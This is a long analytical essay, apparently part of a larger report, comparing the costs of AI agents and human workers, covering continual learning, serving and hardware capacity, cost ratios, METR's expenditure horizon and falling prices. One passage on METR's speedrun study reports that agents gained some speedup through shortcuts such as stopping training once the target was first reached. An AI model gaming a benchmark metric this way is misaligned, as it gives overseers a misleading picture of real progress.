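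Practice could cost more than training. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents made 16 attempts at a task in each round, and 16 attempts at a supervisor's full day of work would cost about $260. Many real tasks don't allow repeated attempts anyway. For example, an agent can't send a customer 16 versions of an email to see which one works. Fallah and colleagues' system learned from one attempt at each scenario and reused that attempt in several rounds of training.

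Companies already run add-ons on a large scale. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) describe services in which hundreds of add-ons share one model, and report that mixing add-ons of different sizes in a batch makes performance very uneven. *MinT* (2026) presents a system that trains add-ons for models of up to about a trillion weights. The system keeps add-ons in fast memory only while they are in use, and in one experiment it handled a catalogue of a million.

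### Updating everyone's model, or learning during the task

A developer can also retrain the shared model on many customers' experience. Everyone then gets the same new version, so batching works as before. Cursor, which makes coding software, has updated its own model from customers' sessions as often as every five hours. Coding suits this approach because many customers have similar problems and the software can track whether they keep the agent's changes.

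Other researchers have built models that learn while they read. Transformer describes Google's Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights in response to unexpected input while the main model stays frozen. This could be cheaper than a huge context window, but so far it has done little for learning that has to last. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports that one such method, which resets after every input, had scores on new tasks that stayed flat or fell.

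| Route | What changes | How often | Cost of updating | Cost of serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full private weights | All the weights in one customer's copy | Nightly in the example | About ten times the chips needed to run the model | Up to 300 times the shared price of output for a lone agent |
| Small add-on | Extra weights, often 1% of the model or less | After a batch of tasks, or nightly | Slightly more hardware than running the model | 1.3 to 4 times the shared price of output with 300 users |
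| Retraining for all users | The shared weights | Every few hours to every few months | High in total, but spread over all customers | No increase |
| Learning during the task | A small memory module or some of the weights | While the model reads | Extra computing for each stretch of text | A small private memory for each agent |

### Sharing what an agent learns

The main argument against treating learning as an expense that protects people is that firms can copy an agent's training. A person who has learned a job can write a manual or teach a colleague, but each new person still has to spend time learning. Once one agent has learned something, every copy can have it. The cost per agent is

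cost per agent = (*L* + *V*)/*n* + *s*

where *L* is the cost of learning the lesson, *V* the cost of testing the changed model, *n* the number of copies that use it, and *s* any extra cost of running each copy.

Suppose it costs $100,000 for an agent to learn a skill and $50,000 to test it, running costs don't change, and training a person in the same skill costs $10,000. Split across ten copies of the agent, learning and testing cost $15,000 per copy, which is more than training the person. The costs are equal at 15 copies, and at 1,000 copies the agent's cost is $150 per copy.

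Pooling work from several users can improve what an agent learns as well as spread the cost. When Lenton and colleagues trained one add-on on puzzles from two users, the saving on unfamiliar puzzles rose from 29% to 40%, though using puzzles from four users did no better. Lessons stored as text are even easier to share. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that lessons stored by one agent also helped agents running on other models. An add-on works only with the model it was trained with, so a firm that switches to a better model has to train the add-on again.

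Confidentiality limits how widely agents can share what they learn. A law firm can't let a model that its competitors use learn from its clients' confidential information. The firm can search its notes for a client's name, but it can't search the model's weights for one. Lenton and colleagues warn that a shared system could pass information from one user to another, but their benchmark doesn't measure such leaks.

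Much of what a supervisor learns, such as which manager's deadlines are real, is also useful only within one firm, so *n* may be three rather than 10,000. Testing then becomes expensive, because a change that improves planning could make the agent worse at spotting fraud, and bad lessons reach every copy as easily as good ones. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned, according to Transformer, that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after release, which also makes the agent harder to supervise.

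If a firm trains an add-on every week for $500 and tests it each time for $10,000, it spends $546,000 a year. For a single agent, that is almost twice the $288,000 that a person paid $1,200 a day earns in 240 days. Split among three agents, it is $182,000 each, or $42,000 each with monthly updates. A firm with few agents therefore has good reason to train rarely and put most lessons in notes, where a reader can see exactly what has changed.

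### Whether agents need continual learning at all

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning a huge bottleneck. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for producing a podcast and found it hard to get humanlike work out of them. Patel argued that large companies were holding back on AI because the models lacked a basic ability that employees have, not because managers were stuck in their ways.

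Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the problem was a distraction. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he called it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" and expected that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues more modestly that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

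Lambert was right that agents could go a long way without lasting changes to their weights. They have since done a great deal this way, including the compiler and the Fermat proof. Mirtaheri and colleagues' results also support his view, since most of the improvement came from records of past attempts.

But in November 2026, Lenton and colleagues reported that three widely available agent programs, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, made no measurable savings on puzzles whose rules had come up before. The programs could store information but mostly kept general advice or nothing useful. When the researchers told them to write, test and store a solution for each type of puzzle, they saved between 62% and 72% on familiar types, but still nothing measurable on unfamiliar ones. That fits Patel's view better, although abstract puzzles are very different from office work.

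The forecasts for continual learning also differed. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel, writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in December 2025, expected companies to release partial versions in 2026 but thought human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years. The puzzle results suggest that commercially available agents don't yet have a satisfying solution. If progress is as gradual as Patel expected, supervisors are more likely to lose their work one skill at a time than all at once. Skills that many firms share would probably go first, because developers can spread the cost of teaching them over the most copies.

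## What it costs to keep agents running, and how many the hardware can carry

The cost argument also assumes that the agent is always on, meaning that it stays available without a fixed end. Running one agent on its own chip day and night is expensive. CoreWeave, a cloud company, charges $8.60 an hour for an Nvidia B200, or roughly $6,200 a month according to the investment firm Cota Capital. But few agents need a chip to themselves, and most supervising agents would spend nearly all day waiting.

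### Computing, checking and waiting

At any moment, an always-on agent is computing, checking for work, or waiting with its state saved. Computing uses a share of a chip's arithmetic, bandwidth and memory. Suppose the supervising agent with 100,000 tokens of notes calls Opus 5.5 every ten seconds. As before, each call adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model, and the agent summarizes often enough to keep its context near 100,000 tokens. Each hour costs $7.20 for re-reading, $3.60 for caching new text and $3.60 for output. The total is $14.40 an hour, or $346 a day, before the cost of the summaries. The ordinary computer that runs the agent's tools adds a few cents an hour.

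Checking whether anything needs attention is cheaper, but checking less often can cost more. An agent that re-reads its notes every four minutes costs about $7 a day, if each check renews Anthropic's five-minute cache. If it checks every ten minutes, the cache expires before each check, and storing the notes again costs 50 cents each time, or $72 a day. Most checks don't need a language model, because a few lines of ordinary code can detect a new message or a finished test for almost nothing.

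A waiting agent needs only disk space. Cloud storage commonly costs ten cents per gigabyte a month. At that price, keeping the cache for the agent's notes costs $3.30 a month with a conventional model and about a cent with DeepSeek's newer model.

A firm can therefore leave the agent on disk and have a small program wake it when a customer writes or another agent gets stuck. Suppose this happens 20 times a day and the agent makes ten calls each time, starting from its notes. Each event costs about 90 cents, including 50 cents to process the notes again, for a total of about $18 a day. The agent computes for only 33 minutes of the 24 hours it is available.

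Under this arrangement, the agent misses anything nobody thought to set a trigger for, such as a customer who has stopped writing. An hourly check of the project's records would catch some of these cases and add at least $12 a day. The agent would still cost less than a tenth as much as one that computes nonstop.

Keeping an agent waiting is expensive if its cache stays in the chip's own memory. Cloud companies rent out only whole chips, as Cota Capital points out, so a firm that rents chips to run an agent pays the same whether the agent is busy or idle.

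### How many agents the chips could run

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many agents could run at once on the AI chips that manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes the method. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips companies can make, so Epoch started from projected memory shipments and converted them into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips. It then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding agents such as Claude Code.

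Estimates of the number of agents per chip come partly from serving benchmarks, which measure how much work a system can do for its users. One of these, AA-AgentPerf, is run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It replays recorded coding sessions to find the most agents a system can run at once at an acceptable speed. The delays between an agent's calls have a median of about one second and never exceed five seconds, according to *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. The agents in this test are therefore busy nearly all the time.

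Outsiders can't run such tests on a model whose weights are secret. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists the cost of an agent-hour as the third input to the estimate, presumably because it indirectly measures how much hardware a closed model uses. If so, the estimate may be too low, because the prices of closed models include profit, which makes the models appear to use more hardware than they do.

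The hardware could run an estimated 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5 alone and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model. One Fable 5 agent therefore uses as much hardware as 32 to 63 DeepSeek agents.

*AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports 57.5 agents per GB300, against 1.4 for the older H200. These results allow a rough check of Epoch's estimate. If Epoch used the same figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it assumed about 33 million chips, each of which could run one or two Fable 5 agents.

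Epoch's revenue estimate also implies an hourly price for an agent. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at the prices current when they wrote, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The top of that range is twice the bottom, as with the 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents, so the calculation may be based on those agents. If so, a fifth of them running all year would supply 53 to 105 billion hours, at about $50 an hour. That is three and a half times the $14.40 for the Opus 5.5 agent, but it is probably out of date, because cached text cost five times as much with Fable 5 as it does now with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

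An agent that mostly waits uses far less capacity than Epoch's agents. The supervisor that computes for 33 minutes a day would need a chip 2.3% of the time. If events came evenly through the day and night, the hardware for 33 million continuous agents could support 1.4 billion such supervisors. If all the events fell within the same eight hours, it could still support 475 million, or more than four for each of the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Hardware will not limit the number of AI supervisors unless other uses take nearly all of it.

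### From agents to full-time workers

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so Epoch counts each nonstop agent as 168/40 = 4.2 workers. By that measure, the 33 to 171 million agents equal roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers, and the 1.9 billion cheaper agents equal 8 billion.

These figures are a ceiling because they assume that every chip runs agents. Epoch AI has found that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Anthropic does build frontier models, but *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Some chips will also arrive late or never. Epoch AI cautions that its shipment data don't show when companies install the chips, and that older ones wear out or lose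 value in the meantime.

The estimate of 4.2 also holds only if agents have enough work to fill nights and weekends. An agent fixing bugs from a long list can work until morning, but one that needs a manager's decision at six in the evening has to wait. The table shows how far the estimate falls if only a fifth of the chips run agents, or if the agents run only during office hours.

| Chips that run agents | Hours per agent per week | Concurrent agents | Equivalent full-time workers |
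|---|---|---|---|
| All | 168 | 33–171 million | 140–720 million |
| All | 40 | 33–171 million | 33–171 million |
| One fifth | 168 | 7–34 million | 28–144 million |
| One fifth | 40 | 7–34 million | 7–34 million |

How much an agent gets done in an hour, compared with a person, depends on the task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world's hardware could support only 6.8 million digital employees in March 2026, but that their output of code and documents could match that of 68 to 680 million people. The same agents were no faster than people at operating ordinary desktop software, with its menus and loading times. They succeeded about as often but needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. An agent working as a supervisor would read and write much faster than a person, but would wait just as long for a customer to reply.

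The hours also don't show whether the agents can do the job. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI already had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. That set has grown a lot since then. But if agents are bad at deciding what a company should build, having 100 million of them doesn't help with that decision, so Epoch's number is best read as a count of available hours.

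### Is capacity keeping up with demand?

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic its chips could do grew only 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The larger figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Li introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* because arithmetic alone is a poor guide. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains how a chip can have spare arithmetic and bandwidth but no room in memory for another user's cache. In that case, more memory lets the chip serve more agents even if its arithmetic is no faster.

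The next chips should continue this trend. Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system handles up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as its GB300. Koparkar works for Nvidia, and the figure is an upper limit, so most customers should expect less.

Demand is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), published in May, estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025, if all of them had run a large open model called Kimi K2.6. The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read for each 1,000 tokens it writes:

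| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Long contexts reduce the number of users each chip can usefully serve at once, because each user's cache takes longer to read. In Epoch's idealized model, adding users to a rack of 72 chips helps up to about 870 users at the shortest context length, but only up to 130 at 25,000 tokens.

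Epoch estimated demand by extrapolating from the heaviest users it knew of. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensively, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily supply that at short contexts but would struggle at contexts of 128,000 tokens. Long contexts would therefore be a large part of the reason for any shortage, and agents that work from short notes would ease it.

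Epoch estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. Even if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, the newer figure, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise 2.2-fold a year, and a tenfold surplus of capacity would disappear in about three years. There are signs that agents are driving the growth in demand. Downing reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter's marketplace, while people used 1.4 trillion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last, because use would grow 4,000-fold in a year.

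The tenfold figure is also uncertain, because it rests on token counts that don't distinguish large models from small ones, and a token from a small model takes much less hardware. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) forecasts a far slower rise of 24-fold by 2030. That is a factor of 2.2 a year from 2026, and capacity could grow faster than that. Goldman still expected chips to be short for 12 to 18 months from May 2026, and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview*, updated in November, describes demand as still exceeding supply.

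### Why agents can get dearer while the technology improves

When chips are plentiful, competition pushes the price of an agent down towards the cost of running it, so better hardware makes agents cheaper. When chips are scarce, the price depends on what the keenest customers will pay for the limited supply. Suppose that demand at a given price grows by a factor *D* in a year, capacity grows by a factor *S*, and each 1% rise in price cuts use by *ε*%. The price then changes by

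price next year / price this year = (*D*/*S*)^(1/*ε*)

With *D* = 10, *S* = 4.6 and *ε* = 1, the price rises 2.2-fold, even though chips become better and more numerous over the same year. If customers are more sensitive to price, with *ε* = 2, the price rises by about half. Improvements can also increase *D*, because work that was too expensive to give to an agent last year becomes worth giving to one.

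This calculation assumes one model of a fixed size, but customers can switch to a smaller one. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter for three years, or around 13-fold a year. Epoch AI therefore expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models. It expects customers to keep those models for their most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users move to small models that will soon match today's best.

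List prices so far don't reflect the shortage, during which Anthropic cut its price for cached text by 60%. But Anthropic has also rationed use by reducing customers' quotas at busy hours and encouraging them to work at other times, as Epoch AI notes. A customer who has hit a quota can't buy another hour at the listed price, so the real price of an agent is higher for that customer. This evidence gives some support to the fourth premise, that agents will go on costing more than people, for the largest models over the next year or so, but very little for the long run.

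### What else the chips could be doing

Econlib's case for human work depends on opportunity cost. For a firm with a limited supply of agent-hours, that is the value of what else it could have done with them. If an agent-hour costs $14.40 but would earn the firm $100 in another job, using it for supervision has an opportunity cost of $100. Anthropic faces this choice on a large scale, because the computing power it sells to customers is not available for its own research.

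Suppose a person would do a day's supervision for *H* dollars, while an agent would do it for *A* dollars and compute for *h* hours. The firm should keep the person only if an agent-hour used elsewhere would earn more than its price by at least

(*H* − *A*)/*h*

For the agent woken by events, *H* is $1,200, *A* is $18 and *h* is 0.56, so the threshold is about $2,100 an hour. An agent that replaces an equally well-paid person by computing for eight hours straight costs $115, and its threshold is $136 an hour. As computing gets scarcer, the firm would give the eight-hour job back to a person long before the supervising job. Supervision would be among the last jobs that people took back from agents, as long as an agent can do it in short bursts. By the time an agent-hour was worth $2,100 elsewhere, firms would also have stopped running most of the agents that needed supervising, except those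 doing extremely valuable work.

Two things could weaken this conclusion. One is that good judgement may require the largest models, whose prices rise most in a shortage. Suppose one Fable 5 supervisor, running for 33 minutes a day, oversees a dozen DeepSeek agents that each work for eight hours. Because Fable 5 needs roughly 40 times as much hardware as DeepSeek, the supervisor would use about a fifth of the project's computing. A firm short of chips might therefore try a smaller model first, but it would have to weigh the saving against the risk of a bad decision that misdirects twelve agents for a day.

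The other is memory. A supervisor that keeps a year of text in a conventional cache ties up the memory of 40 GB300 chips, even when idle. Even at the B200's $8.60 an hour, those chips would cost over $8,000 a day, and they could be running dozens of Fable 5 agents instead. A shortage would make that supervisor too expensive almost at once. With DeepSeek's compression, the same text takes up about a ninth of one chip's memory, which costs $22 a day.

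## Whether agents cost less than people for the same work

An agent that costs $14.40 an hour isn't necessarily cheaper than a person who costs $150, because it may get less done in that hour or fail altogether. The cost ratio accounts for this by dividing the agent's cost by the person's for the same task. Inference costs will keep humans in supervisory roles only if that ratio is above one for supervision and stays there. But nearly all the measurements come from programming and AI research tasks where someone has already set the goal, so they mostly cover the work that supervisors assign.

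### What a fair comparison includes

METR recommends counting everything a firm spends to get a result, including the cost of running experiments. Failed attempts also cost money, and someone has to find out which attempts failed. If every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, the full ratio is

cost ratio = (*I* + *E* + *V*)/(*p* × *H*)

where *I* is the inference cost of one attempt, *E* the cost of its experiments, *V* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that it succeeds, and *H* the cost of having a person do the task. (People fail and need checking too, so *H* should include that.)

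Suppose a task takes a person two hours and costs $300. An agent uses $9 of tokens per attempt, runs no experiments and succeeds half the time. If checking is free, each success costs $18, or 6% of the human price. If someone at $150 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, a success costs $93, or 31%. If checking takes an hour per attempt, a success costs $318 and the person is cheaper. Even with free tokens, the two hours of checking per success would cost $300, the same as having the person do the task.

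Retrying may not work either, since an agent that has misunderstood a task twice will probably misunderstand it again. A firm could instead give the agent one attempt and hand its failures to a person. With 15 minutes of checking, this approach would cost $196.50 on average, or 66% of the human price. The cost measures in GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, also include expert review and human rework.

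### Ord's hourly costs

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but they don't show how much of the growth comes from spending more on each task. In December 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that much of the growth might come from higher spending. Over seven years, models had grown 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency had also improved greatly, so the net effect on cost wasn't obvious. If the cost of a task rises faster than its length, the best agents become more expensive relative to people even as they improve. Ord compared this to Formula 1, which shows what can be done without showing that it is practical.

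Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are human working time, so an agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour, even if the agent finishes in five minutes.

To compare the cost of agents and people, Ord used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached at different budgets. METR's total spending was unsuitable for this comparison because METR lets models keep working long after they have stopped improving. The human line on the chart is almost straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise steeply and then flatten.

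On each curve, Ord marked a sweet spot, where the model's hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%. Hourly costs at the sweet spots ranged from $0.40 to $40, well below the human rate of $120, but costs rose sharply on longer tasks.

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 at the sweet spot | $13 where its plateau begins |
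| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 at the sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and concluded that practical use of agents would fall further behind METR's trend over time.

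Ord didn't put much weight on the highest figures. METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from the price of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower. The chart also included few models, and some curves jumped at the end because the model submitted its answer only then.

### What the budget pays for

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data came to the opposite conclusion. It compared the token cost of tasks that each model had completed near its 50% horizon with the cost of having people do the same tasks. For recent frontier models, the median ratio of model cost to human cost was about 3%. The ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and it was no higher for longer successful tasks than for shorter ones.

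The disagreement is about Ord's division. METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths, so a success on an eight-hour task raises the horizon even if the horizon is only two hours. In the chart Ord used, the cost is the most a model may spend on any one task, and unfinished tasks count as failures. A larger budget raises the horizon by letting the model finish some of the longest tasks, but the model doesn't spend the extra money on short tasks.

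Ord's method can overstate an agent's hourly cost because it divides the spending limit per task by the agent's fitted horizon, even if the agent spends far less than the limit on tasks of that length. Suppose an agent always spends $2 for each hour of human work. With a limit of $16 per task, it can finish some eight-hour tasks, and its fitted horizon is two hours. Ord's method divides $16 by two and gets $8 an hour, four times the actual rate. In METR's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The reanalysis estimates that Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost by between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a false trend.

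The reanalysis is right about this step, because a firm pays only for the tokens its agent uses, not for the full spending limit. Ord's figures are still useful because they show roughly how much a firm must be willing to risk on a single hard task if it wants everything the model can do.

Another way to test Ord's worry is to count a success only if it cost less than a fixed share of the human price. The affordable horizon is then the longest task for which

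P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success) ≥ 50%

This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human price. This suggests that progress did not come mainly from heavy spending, since the tightest cap should then have slowed it a lot. The caps shortened the horizon somewhat at any given time.

The 3% figure is less reliable than the lack of an upward trend. Models may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them, and a task that would have been very expensive to finish appears in the data as a failure. Including failures raised the ratio for OpenAI's early reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and were expensive even when they failed, but changed it little for most others. METR's data didn't separate input tokens from output tokens, so the reanalysis priced them all at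 the average of the two rates. METR also ran different models in different software, which affects their costs, and some models may have been trained on similar tasks. But nobody was trying to keep costs down, so a firm that did might get the same results for less.

Even if all this made the true ratio ten times higher, the agent would still cost only 30% as much as the person. Leaving out the cost of checking is more serious. METR scores most of these tasks automatically, which a firm can do for some software but not for a sales plan. In the example of the two-hour task, the agent also started at 3% of the person's cost, and an hour of checking was enough to make the person cheaper.

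Tasks at work may also be harder than benchmark tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The low cost ratio may therefore apply only to real tasks much shorter than the benchmark suggests, though this doesn't mean that agents cost 33 times more.

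### Small budgets and large ones

Some work has no pass mark, because it's always possible to make a program a bit faster or a design a bit lighter. For such work, METR proposed a measure in July 2026 called the expenditure horizon, the budget above which human labour achieves more than an agent for the same money. If *s*A(*x*) and *s*H(*x*) are the scores an agent and a human reach after spending *x* dollars, the expenditure horizon is the largest *x* for which *s*A(*x*) ≥ *s*H(*x*).

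METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most successful contributors told METR they had spent about 140 hours on six of their improvements, for a total gain of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind other contributions. The estimate was roughly 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

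Six models then worked alone on a version from March 2026 that trained in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. When METR re-ran the results many times to remove lucky measurements, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The two best models still showed small gains, about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Their horizons were $2,300 and $3,300, compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that people had put into the whole contest.

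The estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% gain takes $1,000 of human labour, and rises to $14,400 if it takes $10,000. The estimates also count improvements that the contest wouldn't accept. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's was fit to merge. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

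### Why the agent's advantage runs out

Even if $1,000 spent on an agent achieves more than $1,000 of human work, a firm can't get ten times the gain by running the agent ten times. METR compares this to apple picking, where agents reach only the low branches and a second agent finds the same branches already bare. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by changing a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". People also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but they kept finding new ideas at a fairly steady rate.

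Suppose an agent gains nothing from its first $100 and then 0.25% each time its budget doubles, while people gain 1% for every $2,500 spent.

| Budget | Agent alone | People alone | Up to $900 on the agent, the rest on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.50% | 0.16% | 0.50% |
| $1,600 | 1.00% | 0.64% | 1.07% |
| $3,200 | 1.25% | 1.28% | 1.71% |
| $10,000 | 1.66% | 4.00% | 4.43% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $3,100, but a firm should stop paying for the agent at about $900, when another dollar spent on people would achieve as much as another dollar spent on the agent. By then the agent has achieved a 0.79% improvement, which would have cost nearly $2,000 in human labour. The calculation assumes that the agent's work doesn't make the remaining improvements harder for people to find.

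METR's test setup was also expensive. Each agent had constant access to 32 H100s, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If that share applied at Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300, inference cost only $330 to $990 of it. The human contributors spent little on computing, usually working on a single chip, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. So where the agent lost to people, the price of tokens wasn't the main reason.

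A more efficient setup would have changed the horizon only slightly. Opus 4.8 found about 1.5%, which people could have found for $3,750, so even if the agent had cost nothing, its horizon would have been $3,750 instead of $3,300. The firm would have saved a lot more money on that first 1.5%, but it would still have needed people for the next 1.5%. An agent has to find better ideas to move the horizon much.

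The models in the study are already old. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and Anthropic reported that Opus 5 wasted less effort on dead ends than its predecessor. Other agents had already contributed to the March version of the contest, which probably left fewer easy improvements for METR's agents to find. Both points suggest the horizons are too low for current agents.

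METR's later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured people and agents working together. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that trains a model further. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, that saves $540 of human labour, not counting any difference in the models' own costs. The experiment was a small pilot and didn't test what Fable 5 could do alone, so it doesn't give a new expenditure horizon. But it shows that a better model can replace a lot of human time on a task very similar to the speedrun.

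If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the curves will never cross and there will be no finite horizon to measure. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, the research would be automated by many current definitions.

### How fast prices fall

The fourth premise is that agents will keep costing more than people, but the cost of having an agent do a given job may fall sharply within a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to Ord, points out that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. The cost of reaching any given level of ability was falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an agent first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

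Part of the saving comes from using fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to answer about 27% of a set of very hard maths problems correctly. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third.

The 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch later found is an average over five benchmarks. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each. That cost fell 7 to 10-fold a year on games and puzzles and 16 to 19-fold on maths. It fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a score. Two years later, the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

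If an agent costs *r* times as much as a person, and its cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, the two cost the same after

years = log *r*/log *k*

Even if o3 did cost $350 an hour, that would be 2.9 times Ord's human rate, and the gap would close in eight months if costs fell fivefold a year. A tenfold gap would take about 17 months to close at that pace, or 11 months at Epoch's pace of 13-fold a year.

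Not everyone finds such a steep fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used more than 21,000 listed prices to build several price indices. The answer depends on what the index holds fixed:

| What stays the same | Change in cost over a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Down about 10% per token | Zhu |
| The quality of the model | Down by about half per token | Zhu |
| The score, using the cheapest model that reaches it | Down 13-fold | Roodman and Bye |
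| The task completed | No longer falling | Zhu |

The last row of the table supports Ord the most. Reasoning models had increased tokens per task faster than token prices fell. Zhu's figure probably differs from Epoch's partly because Epoch followed a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Many real buyers are somewhere in between. A firm that uses the newest model for every task may save nothing, but it could get last year's work done for much less.

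The price of reaching a benchmark score is also a poor guide to the price of real work. Zhu found that leaving out tests whose answers may have leaked into training data hardly affected the ranking of models but changed the yearly rate of price decline by two-thirds of its original value. Epoch's response to Ord cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article made a similar point, expecting the price of finished work to fall far more slowly than the price of a score because finished work also involves retries, checking and a person to sign it off. The cost of human checking time certainly doesn't fall 13-fold every year.

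AI companies selling at a loss can't explain most of the fall in prices. A 13-fold fall each year for three years is a total fall of about 2,200-fold, and if a company started selling at half its costs, that would account for only a factor of two.

### Why company bills keep rising

If the cost of a task falls tenfold but employees give agents twenty times as many tasks, a firm's AI bill doubles. Firms also tend to move to better models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because larger models offset the falling prices.

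Some firms have responded by setting spending limits, such as Apple's reported $300 a day for some engineers. A firm can spend more on AI than on staff without paying more for the same work, so these limits don't show that agents cost more than people. Suppose a firm pays ten engineers $1,200 a day each, and they run agents that do the work of another 400 engineers at 5% of the cost. The agents cost $24,000 a day, twice the $12,000 spent on the ten engineers, but hiring people for the same work would have cost $480,000.

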